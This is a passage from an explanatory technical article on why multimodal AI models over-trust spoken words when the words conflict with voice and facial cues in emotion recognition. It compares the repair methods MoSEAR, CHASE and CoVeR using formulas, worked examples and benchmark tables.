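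This is a correlation, so Sun and colleagues also tried changing the video. Much of the model's attention to the video went to walls, furniture and other background, so they used software to find the person in each frame and masked everything else. That cut the number of video tokens to roughly the number of sound tokens. Adding the video to the words and voice had made the model less accurate on conflicting clips, but after the change it made the model more accurate. Masking the background takes few resources and needs no access to the model's internals, so a developer of the form assistant could try it first.

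Wang and colleagues followed the process layer by layer in a small model of their own, LLM-Fusion, which combines features of the words, voice and face. They ran it on the full clip, on the words alone with placeholders for the rest, and on placeholders only. They then measured

alignment = cos(h_full − h_empty, h_words − h_empty),

where each h is the model's internal state at a given layer. Subtracting the empty run removes what the instructions contribute. An alignment of 1 means that the full clip has pushed the model's state in exactly the same direction as the words alone would. It averaged 0.49 to 0.63 over the first two-thirds of the layers, depending on the collection, and rose to 0.68 to 0.81 in the last third, while alignment with the face fell.

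The model had enough evidence to do better. On clips where the words were misleading, its accuracy was 17% to 59% with all three channels and 63% to 87% when the researchers removed the words. Wang and colleagues caution that alignment doesn't measure causal influence. The late rise also happened in clips where the channels agreed, so it can't be used to warn of a conflict. Given one conflicting and one agreeing clip, a detector based on these internal states picked out the conflicting one only 53% to 60% of the time on three of the collections. Comparing the model's answers from each channel alone worked far better, reaching 92% on one collection.

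A larger language model didn't help, but the largest that they tried had only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### MoSEAR: a bounded gate and selective attention

Han and colleagues' repair, MoSEAR, changes both the training and the running of Emotion-LLaMA. They freeze the model and add three small trainable modules, or experts. One processes picture tokens, one processes sound and text tokens, and one processes everything. A gate sets the balance between the first two:

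λ = 0.5 + ε × tanh(s).

Here λ is the weight of the picture expert and 1 − λ the weight of the expert for sound and text. A small network computes s from the clip, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. With ε at 0.1, which worked best, λ can only vary between 0.4 and 0.6. A fixed balance and an unconstrained gate both did worse.

The other part works while the model is answering. An attention head is one of the many parallel attention calculations in each layer. If a layer gives more attention to sound than to picture, MoSEAR looks for heads that lean towards sound even more than the layer does, and moves attention from sound to picture by

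moved = (A − c × V) / (1 + c),

where A and V are the head's attention on sound and picture, and c is the layer's ratio of sound to picture attention. Suppose a head gives 0.6 to the sound and 0.1 to the picture in a layer where c is 2. MoSEAR moves (0.6 − 0.2)/3, or about 0.13, which leaves 0.47 and 0.23. The head now has the same 2-to-1 ratio as its layer.

The scores below average accuracy and recall on CA-MER. PAI is an earlier method that raises attention to the picture in every head.

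| Version | Only the picture is right | Only the sound is right | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-LLaMA | 49.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| Emotion-LLaMA with PAI | 52.1 | 54.0 | 60.6 |
| Emotion-LLaMA with selective attention | 52.3 | 56.1 | 62.1 |
| Experts and gate | 53.9 | 59.6 | 66.6 |
| MoSEAR (experts, gate and selective attention) | 56.4 | 60.3 | 66.8 |

PAI helps when the picture is right but hurts when the sound is right, which is the trade-off Han and colleagues wanted to avoid. Selective attention doesn't hurt, but its gains are small except when only the picture is right. The experts account for most of the improvement and help on all three kinds of clip, which suggests that they improve emotion recognition in general as well as reduce bias.

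Human ratings gave weaker evidence that the bias had been corrected. Raters scored explanations from 1 to 10. MoSEAR raised the average from 5.65 to 6.00 when only the picture conveyed the correct emotion and from 6.39 to 7.16 when only the sound did, so the gap between the two cases grew from 0.74 to 1.16.

MoSEAR also has two limits for the form assistant. Its gate can't give a badly lit face a weight below 0.4, even when the face is so unreliable that it should get almost none. And because words and voice share an expert, the gate can't give the flat voice more weight than the words "I'm fine".

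### CHASE: detect the conflict, then steer

Sun and colleagues' CHASE can separate all three channels. They leave the model frozen and train a small network, the router, which runs in the model's middle and later layers. From the internal state and the current pattern of attention, it estimates the probability p that the channels conflict and a weight for each channel. If p is above 0.7, CHASE picks the four attention heads whose preferences differ most from the router's weights and moves them part of the way:

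new preference = (1 − 0.6p) × old preference + 0.6p × router's weight.

Suppose a head's attention per token favours the words, with preferences of 0.7 for words, 0.2 for voice and 0.1 for face. The router is 90% sure of a conflict and proposes 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. The new preferences are about 0.38, 0.34 and 0.29. CHASE turns each change into a bonus or penalty on the attention scores,

adjustment = 1.4 × ln(new preference / old preference),

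which multiplies the influence of each face token by about 4.4 and that of each word token by about 0.4, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A further adjustment raises attention to the patches of video that matter most to the answer, if they are getting too little.

Steering with the router raised accuracy on conflicting clips from 46.5% to 51.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 47.8% to 53.0% for VITA-1.5. With random steering instead, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy was 45.6%, slightly worse than with no steering, so the router must be using some useful information about individual clips.

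On clips where the channels agreed, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose by about a point, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that CHASE does no harm there. But its macro F1, which weights rare and common answers equally, fell from 44.3 to 39.6, so it must have done worse on some of the less common answers. VITA-1.5 showed no such drop.

Neither model scored as high as Gemini 3 Pro, which got 56.2% on conflicting clips without steering. CHASE can't improve Gemini because it needs the model's attention scores, which companies don't provide when they offer a model only through an online service.

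### CoVeR: judges for each channel

Wang and colleagues found that a model's single-channel answers reveal conflict, and their simplest repair uses those answers to correct the combined one. If the voice or face alone gives an answer on the opposite side of neutral from the words, and by a clear margin, the system uses that answer instead. On one Chinese collection, this raised accuracy on conflicting clips from 58.6% to 72.3% but lowered it on agreeing clips from 93.7% to 86.8%. The face alone is often wrong, and the system then overrides words that pointed to the right answer.

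CoVeR tries to make the single-channel answers more trustworthy by training them. For each clip, the same model answers from the words, from the voice, from the face and from all three, and each single-channel answer has its own label. The unusual step concerns the combined answer:

1. If no judge disagrees with the words, the combined answer learns from the overall label in the normal way.
2. If the voice or face judge clearly disagrees, the combined answer learns nothing from that clip. The judges still learn from their own labels.

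The lesson is withheld because the labels conflict. In the clip of a beaming child announcing a scolding, for example, the words are labelled negative but the clip as a whole is labelled positive. All the answers come from one network, so correcting the combined answer towards "positive" can undo what the network has just learned about judging the words.

CoVeR has two modes. Accuracy mode uses only the combined answer and runs as fast as the original model, though training takes 5.7 times as long. Robust mode also lets the trained judges overrule the combined answer, and takes six times as long to answer. The table uses the 900 clips of MR-Bench-H, and the last column gives results for all the clips together.

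| Version | Words mislead (620 clips) | Face or gesture misleads (280 clips) | All 900 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Fusion, without CoVeR | 58.8% | 93.1% | 69.5% |
| CoVeR, accuracy mode | 61.7% | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| CoVeR, robust mode | 63.0% | 84.8% | 69.8% |

Robust mode gains 1.3 points over accuracy mode when the words mislead and loses 8.8 when the face does. If s is the share of conflicts in which the words are the misleading channel, robust mode comes out ahead only when

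1.3 × s > 8.8 × (1 − s),

so s must exceed 87%. A sarcastic television series might meet that condition. An assistant for people filling in forms, many of whom frown because they are concentrating, probably wouldn't.

Accuracy mode does slightly better in both columns, but its 61.7% on misleading words is still just below the 61.9% for always answering "negative". The clips that a model gets right from voice and face alone give a fairer measure of progress. Adding the words made LLM-Fusion wrong on 32.2% of those clips and CoVeR wrong on 30.1%.

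Some of the other collections have very few conflicting clips. CoVeR raised accuracy on these clips from 38.7% to 47.7% in one collection and from 21.7% to 28.3% in another. With 31 conflicting clips in the first and 36 in the second, the gain is two or three more correct answers in each.

### Judgment, or a bias in a new place?

A model has learned judgment if it weights each channel by the quality of that channel's evidence in the case at hand. If it has only learned to trust the face more, it will do better on tests full of misleading words and worse elsewhere, as PAI and CoVeR's robust mode do. Gains on both kinds of conflict, like those of MoSEAR and CoVeR's accuracy mode, are better evidence of judgment, but they are only as reliable as the labels that define the right answers.

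The router in CHASE is the gate described earlier, which learns to favour the channels whose labels match the overall label. In Sun and colleagues' collection as a whole the words match best, but the two halves differ (1 is a perfect match):

| Match with the overall label | Words | Voice | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| English clips | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Chinese clips | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The words are the best guide to the label in the English clips and the worst in the Chinese clips. This might reflect how people express themselves in the two languages, but it could equally reflect how researchers selected and labelled the clips. They chose half of the Chinese clips because the channels conflict, which wasn't a criterion for the English ones, and different annotators labelled the channels. A router trained on both sets could learn to rely on the voice of Chinese speakers and the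 words of English speakers, and it would score well by doing so.

CoVeR's judges have a similar problem. People had labelled each channel separately in the Chinese collections but not in the English ones, so Wang and colleagues trained a small model on each channel to predict the overall label and used its predictions as that channel's labels. On one of the English collections, the correlation between these predictions and the overall label was 0.68 for words, 0.18 for voice and 0.09 for face, so a face judge trained on them isn't learning much about faces.

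CoVeR also doesn't teach the model to judge between channels, because the combined answer gets no feedback about which one was right when they clearly disagree. The combined answer becomes more accurate because confusing examples no longer disturb its training.

As for MoSEAR, it is a rebuilt Emotion-LLaMA, so Emotion-LLaMA's influence on CA-MER's labels may work in its favour too.

A cleaner example of correcting such a bias comes from outside emotion. Ma and Lin took pairs of music clips for which the same question had different answers, and combined each clip's picture with each soundtrack to make four versions. They labelled each version by the channel the question named. For "Is there a cello sound?" the soundtrack decided the answer, whatever was on screen. Across the four versions the picture predicted the label no better than chance, so a model could only learn to use the sound. After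 training, on new questions of this kind, the picture's share of the influence on the answer fell by 59.9%, and the model followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often when picture and sound conflicted.

The method also includes questions about the picture, whose labels come from the picture. The model therefore can't succeed by always trusting the sound, and has to work out from the question which channel to use. This is a limited but real form of judgment, and it was possible because every question had a checkable answer.

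A developer could use Ma and Lin's design to teach a model to answer "What does the user's voice sound like?" without being swayed by the words, and to answer a matching question about the face. Unlike "How is the user feeling?", each of these questions names a channel. The frustration study suggests starting with this training, since the models it tested called a frustrated voice neutral even when asked only about the voice. Deciding what a flat voice means would still require different labels, from speakers who said afterwards how they had felt.
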